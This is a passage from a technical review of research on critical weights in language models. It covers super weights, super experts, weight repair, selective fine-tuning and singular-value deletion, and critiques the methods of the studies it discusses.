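| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
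| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Each neuron can be removed with little effect as long as one of the others remains. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a tightly coupled circuit whose members compensate for one another. If these are the four coordinates that Su and colleagues found, there may be a simpler explanation. One massive value would still dominate the token's vector after normalisation, so later layers would continue to treat that token as special unless all four were lost.

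If that is right, Llama-3.2-1B may have no super weight in the strict sense, meaning a single weight whose removal is catastrophic, but rather four weights whose removal is catastrophic only together. Deleting two weights would then not reveal the effect, even if both were among the four. The single-weight result in Llama-7B and Mistral-7B would be the extreme case of a more general dependence on a few weights.

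Qin and colleagues also tested whether their result was robust. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, they found the same three neurons with 16 different inputs, covering several kinds of text and five languages. Very short inputs were less reliable in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where texts of fewer than ten tokens gave between 10 and 39 critical neurons and longer ones always gave seven. Removing the same seven neurons also destroyed Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B. In three small models, the damage was practically identical with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so numerical overflow doesn't explain it.

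Removing as many as 1,000 neurons, starting with those that had the largest activations, raised perplexity only modestly in three models of about 70 billion weights. This is puzzling, because if the critical values are massive activations, they should have ranked first. Perhaps the ranking used averages over many tokens, which would hide a spike at only one or two.

### Mixture-of-experts models

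All the models so far are dense, meaning that every token uses every weight. Many of the largest recent models instead replace the MLP in a block with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores are used. With $x$ for the token's vector and $W_G$ for the router, the layer computes

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} G_i\,\mathrm{MLP}_i(x),\qquad G=\mathrm{softmax}(xW_G).$$

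The router sends tokens to different experts, so there may be no single weight that affects every token. But massive activations occur mainly at the first token, so one expert could still produce them if the router always sent that token to it.

Su and colleagues found this in work published at the ICLR 2026 conference. They recorded the largest value that each expert's down projection produced. They called an expert a super expert if its value was in the top 0.5%, exceeded a tenth of the overall maximum, and occurred in a layer where massive activations form. Three of the 6,144 experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B met all three criteria. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, and the next-highest value from any other expert was 63.5.

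Su and colleagues measured the super experts' importance by skipping them whenever the router selected them. As controls, they skipped the same number of random experts, drawn once from all layers and once from the same layers as the super experts. Accuracy is the average over nine general tests for the first three models in the table, and over five harder tests in science, mathematics and programming for DeepSeek-R1.

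| Model | Super experts | Perplexity, intact | Super experts skipped | Random experts skipped | Accuracy, super experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 60.3% → 43.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 | 67.8% → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 | 75.6% → 1.8% |

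Perplexity is a poor measure of the damage in these models. It rises far less than in the dense models, even though each deletion removes millions of weights. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose by only 56%, while accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. The damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which ruins any task that requires long reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept most of its accuracy on the general tests, but its average on harder tests that required long reasoning fell from 69.4% to 4.0%.

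The random controls match the super experts in number and, in one version, in layer, but not in how often or for which tokens the router selects them. Su and colleagues found that the first token's router scores strongly favour the super experts. Their comparison with three experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B is more informative. Those experts also produce extreme values, yet skipping them left perplexity at 8.71. Large outputs apparently matter when they arise early enough for later layers to depend on them.

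Skipping all three super experts eliminated the massive activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. But deleting the super weight in Llama-7B left the attention sinks in place, possibly because a quarter of the massive activation remained.

Su and colleagues then found one critical weight in each of the three experts, all in row 940 of the down projection. Deleting just these three weights again made the model repetitive. Wesel (2025) reports a similar result in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post for the company Ceramic AI. Wesel adapted the original search code to mixture-of-experts models and deleted every weight for which the values entering and leaving the down projection were both above 50. Qwen3 could no longer write coherent text, and its critical weights were in the same three experts. The other three models also had spikes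 but remained coherent after the deletions.

Wesel's evidence is weaker than the peer-reviewed study's. The accuracy test used only 570 questions, and the sample outputs were generated at a temperature of 2.0, which makes any model's text more erratic. At ordinary settings, the damaged Qwen3 often ended its message immediately. Wesel also found that some spikes appeared only with the prompt from the original code and disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. At least in these models, a single prompt can therefore produce false candidates, which is a reason to confirm each one by deletion.

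Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is different because of how Alibaba trained the router. Mixture-of-experts training usually penalises uneven use of the experts. Qwen3's training measured the unevenness over a large batch of text instead of small portions of it, which lets individual experts specialise more. Wesel did not test this explanation, because doing so would require expensive training runs. The explanation also doesn't account for the super experts in Mixtral and DeepSeek. Those models may depend on an expert whose large output is the sum of many moderate products. If so, no single weight would stand out in a search, and deleting any one of them would do little harm.

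## Repairing or retraining the critical weights

Even if deleting a weight breaks a model, other weights might be able to take over its function. An experimenter can test this by deleting the weight and training others to compensate. This test doesn't show whether a critical weight is a good one to train when the model has to learn something new.

### A repair in OLMo-1B

*Superweight Damage Repair in OLMo-1B Utilizing a Single Row*, a LessWrong post by an independent author, describes an attempt at such a repair on a laptop. The author deleted one of OLMo-1B's two listed super weights, at row 1764 and column 1710 of the down projection in layer 1. This raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model continued the prompt "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean".

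The author then froze the whole model and added a trainable vector $\Delta$ to the damaged row:

$$W'=W_{\text{broken}}+e_{1764}\,\Delta^\top,$$

where $e_{1764}$ has a 1 at position 1764 and zeros elsewhere. This patch consists of 8,192 numbers, one for each hidden neuron, and it can only change what the layer writes to coordinate 1764 of the residual stream. Training lasted 400 steps, with two short texts per step from WikiText-2. The patched model learned to match the intact model's predictions instead of predicting the text itself, so it had little to gain from merely picking up the style of Wikipedia.

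Perplexity fell to 25.2, and the model answered the Tokyo prompt correctly. The patch undid about 93% of the increase in loss per token, but perplexity was still 45% higher than in the intact model.

The author had expected the patch to restore the deleted weight, but concluded that it compensated for the loss in a different way. The cosine similarity between the patch and the original row was only about 0.13. Performance also dropped considerably when the author kept only the 16 largest entries of the patch, which is good evidence that the repair was spread over many weights.

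The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence. The patch has a length of about 3.0, while the largest weight in OLMo-1B is about 0.83. A patch of that length that fully restored the deleted weight and also changed the rest of the row in unrelated ways would have a similarity of at most $0.83/3.0\approx0.28$. A value of 0.13 is therefore compatible with restoring about half of the weight.

The patch may also have used OLMo-1B's other super weight. Apple's published coordinates put it in the same row, at column 8041, and the author left it in place. Enlarging it could have rebuilt much of the massive activation at coordinate 1764. A stricter test would keep columns 1710 and 8041 at zero during the repair, so only ordinary weights could take over.

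The study is small and informal. It covers one deleted weight and one patched row, and the author measured recovery on the same kind of text used for training. The author reports no attempt to patch a different row, which would show whether the repair has to be made at the damaged coordinate.

The author also suggests that the deleted weight served a "water neuron", because the damaged model repeated "mar" and its predictions changed most on words such as "lobster" and "North Sea". The choice of test text may explain the changes on those words, since the validation part of WikiText-2 opens with an article on the European lobster and a sample taken from there would use them often.

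The repair suggests that other weights could perform the deleted weight's function, but doesn't prove it, because the patch could also change the value at the deleted position. BERT provides stronger evidence, because it lost far less accuracy when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled its two critical coordinates before fine-tuning than when they did so afterwards.

### Training only the largest weights

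*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* tests whether critical weights are good ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions for three epochs, updating only a selected group of weights in each run.

| Weights trained | Number | OLMo-1B, ARC-Easy | OLMo-7B, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
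| Largest | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Largest and their neighbours | about 900 | 24.96% | 26.3% |
| Largest and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random, in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not given |

Guessing would score about 25%, so training the largest weights destroyed the ability it was meant to improve. Training the same number of random weights raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a parameter's importance does not make it trainable in isolation. They ran the random control with only one seed, on the smaller model.

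The neighbourhood test trains each selected weight along with the eight entries around it in the matrix. This adds little, because the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary and shuffling them would not change what the model computes. Four of the eight neighbours share neither a row nor a column with the selected weight, so they have no special connection to it.

A whole row is a more meaningful neighbourhood. The OLMo-1B repair trained the 8,192 weights in one row, including the positions of both super weights, while everything else stayed frozen, and the model improved greatly. The model had to recover an old ability rather than learn a new task, but the repair still shows that training can succeed at super-weight positions with the rest of the model frozen.

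Training also seems to have become unstable in the collapsed runs. In one neighbourhood run on OLMo-1B, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92. In OLMo-7B, four of the trained groups scored exactly 26.1%, which suggests the models were giving nearly the same answers regardless of which weights had changed. But when only the largest weights were trained, the training loss fell while perplexity on other text rose sharply, which the paper interprets as memorisation.

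### The low-rank controls

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves the original matrix $W$ frozen and learns an update made from two thin matrices,

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. Subramanian and colleagues used $r=8$. Each entry of $\Delta W$ depends on a row of $B$ and a column of $A$, so the update changes the whole matrix in a coordinated way without training every entry separately.

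LoRA on the down projections reached 68.77% on OLMo-1B, so the model can learn the task through these matrices. LoRA reached 66.88% when applied to the attention matrices instead. The paper attributes LoRA's advantage over sparse training to coordinated updates. But the down-projection version trains 1.31 million parameters, 320 times as many as the random control, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of coordination from that of training more parameters.

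The advantage over random weights is also uncertain. Over ten seeds, attention LoRA averaged 62.90% on OLMo-1B, below the 64.18% from the single random-weight run. On OLMo-7B, it averaged 66.05%, compared with 77.3% in the main results and 73.3% for the intact model. Differences this large between runs of the same method probably come from different settings, which makes small gaps between methods hard to interpret.

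In another control, the researchers found the 1,000 largest entries of a trained LoRA update and trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy on OLMo-1B was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without the restriction. They contrast this with super weights, whose removal is catastrophic. However, a model trained with those positions frozen can learn to do without them, while a super weight is deleted after training. A fair comparison would set the 1,000 largest entries to zero in the finished update.

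### The curvature explanation

Subramanian and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for why training the largest weights fails. The first assumes that fine-tuning happens in a small subspace of all possible weight changes. If the subspace has a random orientation, training $k$ of $N$ weights captures on average a fraction $k/N$ of it. For 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B, that is about six millionths. The fraction is the same for large, small and random weights, so this argument cannot explain why only the large ones caused a collapse, as they acknowledge.

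Their second argument concerns the inputs. An output of the layer is $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so the gradient and the curvature of the loss $L$ for a single weight are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}^2}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial y_i^2}\,x_j^2 .$$

If a weight's input is $M$ times the typical size, its gradient is $M$ times as large and its curvature $M^2$ times as large. An optimiser that divided the gradient by the curvature would therefore change this weight by $1/M$ as much as a typical one, so both changes would have the same effect on the output.

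The experiments used AdamW, which instead divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so all weights change by roughly similar amounts. If a weight's input is 1,000 times the typical size, a step on that weight changes the output 1,000 times as much as the same step on a weight with a typical input. This could make training unstable, but a smaller learning rate (which controls the size of each step) should prevent that.

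The weight's size appears in neither formula, so the argument applies to weights with large inputs. A large weight with an ordinary input should have ordinary curvature. To explain the collapse, the paper proposes a feedback loop in which a large weight produces large activations, then large gradients and larger updates. It presents this as a plausible mechanism rather than a proof. AdamW's rescaling would weaken the link between large gradients and larger updates.

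The measurements give limited support. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the researchers compared the curvature at large weights with the curvature at random positions in the same matrix. They expected a ratio of around 100, but the mean was 2.48 and the median was 0.86, so more than half of the large weights had lower curvature than the random ones. The maximum was 74.5. They attribute the shortfall partly to noise, but one would also expect it if only a few large weights have extreme inputs. They did not report the same measurements for the OLMo models, where the training had failed.

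### Choice of weights and learning rate

The paper contradicts itself about how the weights to train were selected. The methods and results tables describe ranking by magnitude, but the limitations section refers to the positions that Yu and colleagues found from activation spikes. Their directory lists only two positions for OLMo-1B, far fewer than the 100 or 8,192 weights that were trained. Nearly all the trained weights must therefore have been chosen by magnitude, and the same paper found that deleting the largest weights in five other models did no measurable harm. The experiment therefore tested the effect of training large weights, most of which were probably not super weights.

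The random weights may also differ from the largest weights in location. The ranking covered the attention matrices as well as the MLP, and only 52 of the 100 largest weights were in the down projections, where all the random weights were. A closer control would draw random weights from the same matrices as the largest weights, or train the largest weights without the two known super weights.

Subramanian and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 in all the training experiments and report no others, but the best rate depends on which weights are trained and how many. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained randomly chosen weights in the attention matrices of OPT models and tuned the rate for each number of weights. The best rate rose as they trained fewer weights, reaching 0.1 when they trained 0.001% of the model. With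 the rate tuned, training 0.001% of OPT-13B gave an average score of 75.15, compared with 75.82 for full fine-tuning.

The random control in OLMo-1B trained an even smaller share of the weights, about 0.0003%, at a learning rate that could be up to a thousand times too low for them. The same rate may have been too high for some of the largest weights. Results at a single learning rate therefore cannot show which group is better to train, only that the large weights were much easier to disrupt at that rate.

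The paper attributes the disruption partly to the size of the changes, since more than a third of the trained weights changed by over 10%. But AdamW's steps hardly depend on a weight's size, so the same step is a larger percentage of a smaller weight. In OLMo-1B, the large weights averaged 0.206, about 58 times the size of their neighbours. Their average change of 8% would be about 0.017, which is several times the size of a typical neighbour. Random weights may well have changed by a far larger percentage, yet accuracy improved.

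### Small weights and principal weights

Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found the same order in BERT-base. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, they fine-tuned the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, training 1% of its weights at a time. Accuracy was highest when they trained the smallest weights, lower with random weights and lowest with the largest. They interpret this as a sign that large weights hold features from pre-training and adapt less easily.

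This comparison also used one seed and one learning rate, 0.00009. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues found that the best rate for small weights was 0.001, about 11 times higher. The shared rate was probably too low for the small weights, so the fact that they still led is more convincing. The large weights might also have done better at another rate.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their method, which trains only the smallest weights, with ordinary fine-tuning, and tuned the learning rate for each. Across seven language tasks, their method raised the average score from 84.58 to 85.65 for BERT-base and from 87.12 to 87.92 for OPT-1.3B. Training only the small weights can evidently be enough to learn a new task. This fits with pruning results in which deleting many small weights does little harm, because weights that the model hardly uses can be retrained for a new task.

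But the weights a model depends on can also be good ones to train. In *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) approximated each matrix using only its largest singular values, then selected the weights at the positions where the approximation had its largest entries, which they call "principal weights". When they added a little random noise to the principal weights of LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity rose sharply and the model no longer placed Madrid in Spain. Adding the same noise to weights chosen in other ways had little effect.

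Liu and colleagues then trained only the top 5% of principal weights. On eight common-sense tests, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 84.66%, compared with 83.53% after full fine-tuning, and LLaMA-3-8B averaged 87.88%, compared with 86.64%. Selecting weights by their original magnitude worked poorly. The success with principal weights contradicts any general rule that sensitive weights are bad to train. It doesn't show whether training a few thousand critical weights would be enough, because 5% of a 7-billion-weight model is about 350 million weights.

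*Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) reports that it is also effective to train only the largest weights in selected layers, usually about as many as LoRA would train. The main drawback it gives is that choosing weights by magnitude ignores the new task.

Which weights change most also depends on the kind of training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, targets principal weights. Reinforcement learning, where the model receives rewards for answers that a program can check, changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. Numerical precision partly explains this. At low precision, rounding can erase a very small update to a large weight but preserve the same update to a small one, so a large weight may stay the same throughout training.

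## Deleting singular values instead of entries

The experiments described so far deleted individual weights, neurons or whole experts. Another way to compare large with small is to delete singular values, which removes patterns that run through the whole matrix. The largest singular values matter most, but in the MLP matrices of Pythia-410M, the smallest tenth matters more than the tenths in the middle.

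### How the deletion works

The singular value decomposition can also be written as a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

Component $k$ measures how far the input points along the direction $v_k$, multiplies the result by $s_k$ and writes it to the output along $u_k$. The LessWrong post *six and a half intuitions for svd* compares the components to neurons without a nonlinearity. Each has an input direction and an output direction, at right angles to those of all the others. To delete component $r$, Staats and colleagues set $s_r$ to zero and multiply the factors back together, which gives

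$$\widetilde W = W - s_r\,u_r v_r^\top .$$

A small invented matrix shows how this differs from deleting an entry:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\widetilde W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $W$ are 1 and 0.2. The first applies when the two inputs rise and fall together, and the second when they move in opposite directions. Deleting the 0.2 changes every entry by 0.1 and makes none of them zero, but the new matrix maps inputs such as $(1,-1)$ to zero. Setting one of the 0.4 entries to zero would instead remove one connection, and the matrix would still give a nonzero output for every nonzero input.

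In a real matrix, the change to each entry is much smaller. The up projection of Pythia-410M has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. If its entries were random with standard deviation $s$, its largest singular value would be about $96s$, and deleting it would change a typical entry by

$$\frac{96s}{\sqrt{4096\times1024}}\approx 0.05\,s .$$

Unlike the errors from deleted entries, those from deleted components can't reinforce or cancel one another. The output directions are perpendicular, so for any input $x$ the squared error is exactly the sum of the separate squared errors,

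$$\|\Delta x\|^2=\sum_{k\ \text{deleted}} s_k^2\,(v_k\cdot x)^2 .$$

Deleting singular values creates no zero entries to skip. It saves memory only if the engineer stores the remaining components as two thin matrices. For Pythia's up projection, these take less space than the original matrix only after more than 20% of the singular values are deleted. As with entries, deleting the smallest singular values removes less mass than deleting the same number of any others.

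### Deleting one tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M and divided them into deciles of about 102 values each. They chose one type of matrix at a time, such as the up projections, and deleted the same decile in every block. Then they measured how much perplexity rose on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

The deciles contain equal numbers of singular values but unequal mass. The table gives each decile's share of the total mass for a random matrix with the shape of Pythia's up and down projections, calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

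| Decile | Share of the mass |
|---|---|
| Largest | 19.5% |
| Fifth largest | 10.0% |
| Sixth largest | 8.4% |
| Smallest | 3.3% |

If harm depended only on mass, deleting the smallest decile of singular values would do a third to two fifths as much harm as deleting a middle decile. Pythia's real MLP matrices have outliers at both ends, and the low outliers reduce the smallest decile's share of the mass further.

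Deleting the largest decile of singular values did the most harm in every type of matrix. In the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, the harm declined as the deleted singular values got smaller. In the up and down projections, it rose again at the smallest decile, whose deletion did more harm than deleting any of the intermediate ones. Relative to its mass, deleting the smallest decile therefore did at least about two and a half times as much harm as deleting one from the middle.

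In the later version of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, Staats and colleagues divide the singular values at the edges of the random range instead of at the middle of the ranking. They report that deleting the values outside the range raises perplexity far more than deleting values inside it.

The up and down projections in Pythia-410M are a good test because each has only 1,024 singular values, which would all be well above zero in a random matrix of the same shape. But the model is small and has no gate projection. The February 2025 version reports deletions in Pythia and BERT, but for Llama-3.1-8B it only analyzes the weights and activations. It therefore gives no direct evidence that deleting small singular values harms a modern gated MLP.

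Massive activations may be one reason why the largest decile matters so much. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang et al. (2025) found that a matrix's leading right singular vector, the input direction it amplifies most, triggers tokens whose vectors become extremely long. This resembles the account of Llama-2-7B in which the first token's vector turns toward one particular direction. But the matrix they analysed is a linear approximation of whole modules, so the result doesn't identify a particular singular value of a down projection.

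### Overlap with the activations

To measure how closely the singular vectors line up with the data, Staats and colleagues ran text from WikiText or BookCorpus through the models and calculated the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. Its eigenvectors $f_j$ are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently of one another (in the sense of being uncorrelated), and each eigenvalue gives the variance along one of them. For each singular value, they then looked for the eigenvector that best matched its input direction:

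$$O_k=\max_j\,(v_k\cdot f_j).$$

A value of 1 means that the component reads exactly one of these directions. In block 10 of Pythia, the overlap in the up and down projections is high for the largest and smallest singular values and much lower in between. In the same block of Llama-3.1-8B, it is high for the small singular values of the gate and up projections but minimal in the down projection. Staats and colleagues suspect that some of the down projection's weights are redundant because it comes at the end of a gated unit. But in block 5, the down projection's smallest singular values also overlap with the activations, so the gate can't be the whole explanation.

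Before training, the singular directions do not overlap with the activations. After 1,000 updates, the directions with large singular values already line up with the activations in every type of matrix in block 10 of Pythia. For small singular values, the overlap appears only late in training in the down projection and grows sharply at that stage in the up projection. Staats and colleagues suggest that the small values may hold more sophisticated concepts, which the model learns later. The timing is compatible with that, but they did not identify any concepts.

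A high overlap doesn't by itself make a component important. The measure takes the best match among all the eigenvectors and ignores their eigenvalues, so a component can score equally well whether the inputs vary greatly or hardly at all in the direction it matches. The second case could arise without the model learning anything useful in that direction. Training usually includes regularisation, which steadily shrinks the weights. If the inputs hardly vary in some direction, the data do little to counteract this shrinkage, and the singular value for that direction could become small. The component would then overlap with an eigenvector and be harmless to delete. The perplexity results rule this out as a complete explanation for Pythia, but it remains possible for Llama-3.1-8B.

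### Why a small singular value can matter

The error formula for a layer's output needs both the singular value and the inputs. With $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, deleting component $k$ causes an expected squared error of

$$s_k^2\;v_k^\top\Sigma\,v_k ,$$

which is the component's mass times the average squared size of the input along its direction. A small singular value can therefore contribute more than a large one if the inputs are large enough in its direction. Under the second-order approximation for the whole model, the loss rises by half this error times $u_k^\top H_z u_k$, the sensitivity of later layers to the output direction.

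Suppose the two inputs to the 2 by 2 matrix above usually move in opposite directions. Their typical size is 10 along that direction and 1 along the direction in which they move together.

| | Inputs move together | Inputs move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the mass | 96% | 4% |
| Typical size of the input | 1 | 10 |
| Typical size of the output | 1 | 2 |
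| Share of the squared output | 20% | 80% |

The intact matrix maps the input $(7,-7)$ to $(1.4,-1.4)$. Deleting the small singular value changes this output to $(0,0)$. Deleting the large singular value leaves the output at $(1.4,-1.4)$ and affects only the weaker signal. For example, the input $(0.7,0.7)$ would then give $(0,0)$ instead of $(0.7,0.7)$.

The example also shows how a singular value could become small while remaining important. If both singular values had started at 1, the frequent direction would have produced an output ten times as large as the other direction's. Reducing its singular value to 0.2 lowers the ratio to 2 to 1, so both signals can influence later layers. Setting it to zero removes a signal that training had only weakened.

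Staats and colleagues explain why the shape of the matrix matters. A random square matrix has some singular values close to zero, so a very small one after training may be left over from initialisation. In a random non-square matrix, all the singular values are well above zero, so a much smaller one after training is a sign that training reduced it.

The up projection of Pythia-410M has more rows than columns, so it cannot stretch any input by less than its smallest singular value. If its entries were random with standard deviation $s$, its singular values would lie between about $32s$ and $96s$, and it would stretch a typical input direction by about $64s$. If training cut the response to one frequent direction to a fifth of that, or $12.8s$, the smallest singular value would be at most $12.8s$, far below the random range.

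The same explanation fits the down projection less well. Pythia's down projection has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, so it maps at least 3,072 perpendicular input directions to zero. Training could suppress a frequent input by turning the rows of the matrix away from it, without producing a small singular value. A small singular value in such a matrix instead corresponds to an output direction along which the layer writes only weakly to the residual stream. This could explain why block 10 of Llama-3.1-8B has low outliers in the gate and up projections but none in the down projection. Pythia's down projection does have them, so something else must be involved, perhaps later layers that are sensitive to a weak output.

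For the NeurIPS version, Staats and colleagues developed a linear random-matrix model to explain how small singular values can have more informative vectors than larger ones. A linear model can produce this effect, as the 2 by 2 example shows, because the effect requires only inputs of different sizes and no interaction between neurons. How often it occurs in real models depends on the inputs. Calculating $s_k^2\,v_k^\top\Sigma v_k$ for every component would show how much of the harm from deleting the smallest decile this effect explains.

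### Components that look random but matter

Staats and colleagues treat a spectrum that fits random matrix theory as a sign that the matrix has learned little, but the rest of the network may still depend on that matrix. An appendix to the February 2025 version of their paper demonstrates this with small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

One experiment compared a fully trained network, which reached 53.5% accuracy, with one whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random starting values, which reached 46%. Singular values were then deleted from the first two layers of both networks until the sum of the values (not of their squares) had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance.

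The later layers had learned to use the particular random outputs of the frozen layers, which were never trained. A second experiment found the same effect in a network trained so that its weights stayed close to their starting values. Deleting the smallest 20% of the singular values lowered its accuracy considerably, while the same deletion hardly affected a network trained in the usual way. These classifiers are tiny and have no attention, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in a transformer. But they show that a component can be necessary even though training never changed it, because the layers after it adapted to it. The term "information" can easily conflate whether the network needs a component with whether training changed it.

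Conversely, a component may differ from a random one without being necessary, so deleting components from Pythia gives stronger evidence of their importance than the shape of its spectrum does.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The importance of small singular values also depends on when the experimenter deletes them. Staats and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted the same decile of singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning.

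Deleting the largest decile of singular values lowered accuracy sharply, both before and after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest decile before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation across five training runs, but deleting it afterwards caused a steep drop. Staats and colleagues say in the description of their published code that the smallest decile can be the third most important of the ten.

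Much of that importance probably comes from the MLP, though the experiment did not separate its effect from that of attention. BERT's attention matrices are square, and in a random square matrix the smallest 10% of singular values hold less than 0.1% of the mass, compared with 3.3% in a random matrix of the MLP's shape.

The experiment doesn't establish the February 2025 version's conclusion that fine-tuning refines the model mainly through its small singular values, which become important only afterwards. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from an earlier deletion, but no training follows a deletion made after fine-tuning. BERT's two critical LayerNorm coordinates showed the same pattern. Pythia's small singular values mattered without any fine-tuning for a task, which also counts against a literal reading of the conclusion.

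Testing the damaged BERT before fine-tuning, on the masked-word prediction it was originally trained for, would show whether the small singular values already mattered. Fine-tuning the other damaged model again would show how easily it recovers. The abstract of the NeurIPS version is more careful. It reports the smallest decile's rank after fine-tuning but does not say that fine-tuning works mainly in that decile.

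### When removing small components helps

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which deletes the smaller singular values of chosen matrices after training. On some tasks, this made the model markedly better. The improvement seems to contradict the findings above, since we would expect deleting small singular values to hurt the model if they carry important information.

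Staats and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues found in 2022 that small singular values were essential, but they had fine-tuned their models before compressing them. Sharma and colleagues tested without additional fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues also suggest a link to alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions. Alignment can lower performance on some tasks, so deleting the components that hold it might raise scores. They warn that compressing an aligned model could also remove its alignment. The concern is reasonable, but their fine-tuning evidence comes from BERT answering yes-or-no questions, and they did not test an aligned chatbot.

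Other differences between the experiments could also explain most of the disagreement, even without fine-tuning. LASER changes specific matrices in specific layers, whereas the Pythia test deletes the same decile in every block at once. One layer may contain components that interfere with a task even if small components are useful in the model as a whole, and a search over layers is designed to find such exceptions. The experiments also measure different outcomes, and a deletion could raise perplexity and still improve a task score.

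LASER is therefore good evidence that some small components hurt performance on some tasks, but it doesn't show that small components could be removed throughout a model. A direct comparison would delete singular values and individual entries separately in the same model, and measure task scores and perplexity each time.

### Fine-tuning within the largest components

If fine-tuning relied mainly on small singular values, a method that could only use the directions of the largest ones should perform badly. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, developed such a method. They take the $r$ largest singular values of a matrix with their singular vectors, freeze them, and train only a small $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$ between them:

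$$\Delta W = U_r S_r\,R\,V_r^\top .$$

The update can read only from the top $r$ input directions and write only to the top $r$ output directions. With $r=16$, it has 256 trainable numbers, whatever the size of the matrix. Ordinary LoRA at the same rank trains 131,072 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Even so, LoRA-XS matched or exceeded LoRA's performance on tests that included language understanding, common sense and mathematics.

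This shows that a model can learn many tasks without changing its response to the directions of the small singular values. Ordinary fine-tuning can use every direction, so it may still change that response. The top directions were clearly better than random ones on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the two performed about equally on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews. Bałazy and colleagues suggest that SST-2 has less in common with language modelling.

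Bałazy and colleagues' theoretical argument for the top directions is less convincing than the results. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a matrix's largest singular components give its closest approximation at a given rank, so the best directions for fine-tuning would be the top singular vectors of the average gradient. They argue that the weights can stand in for that gradient because the weights are a sum of past gradients and those gradients resemble the ones at the end of training. But near the end of training the average gradient should be close to zero, and its remaining direction needn't match that of the weights. They also assume that the gradients on the new task resemble those from pre-training.

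*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* supports the same conclusion, since its principal weights are chosen using an approximation that keeps only the largest singular values. Liu and colleagues report that training only these weights also preserved up to 20% more of the model's earlier knowledge than full fine-tuning or LoRA. One might have expected changes to the most sensitive weights to cause more forgetting.

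### Small components of the update

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines the singular values of the change that fine-tuning made, instead of those of the fine-tuned matrix. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, keeps the $k$ largest singular components of the difference, and adds these back to the original:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}},\qquad \widetilde W=W_{\text{base}}+U_kS_kV_k^\top .$$

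The aim was to remove shortcuts, which are rules that work on most training examples for the wrong reason. For instance, a model might learn to classify a comment as abusive because it mentions a particular group of people. Such a model has a gap between its high average accuracy and its low accuracy on examples where the rule fails. Deleting the small components reduced this gap on all four classification tests in three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the gap shrank by a factor of up to five on CivilComments, a set of online comments.

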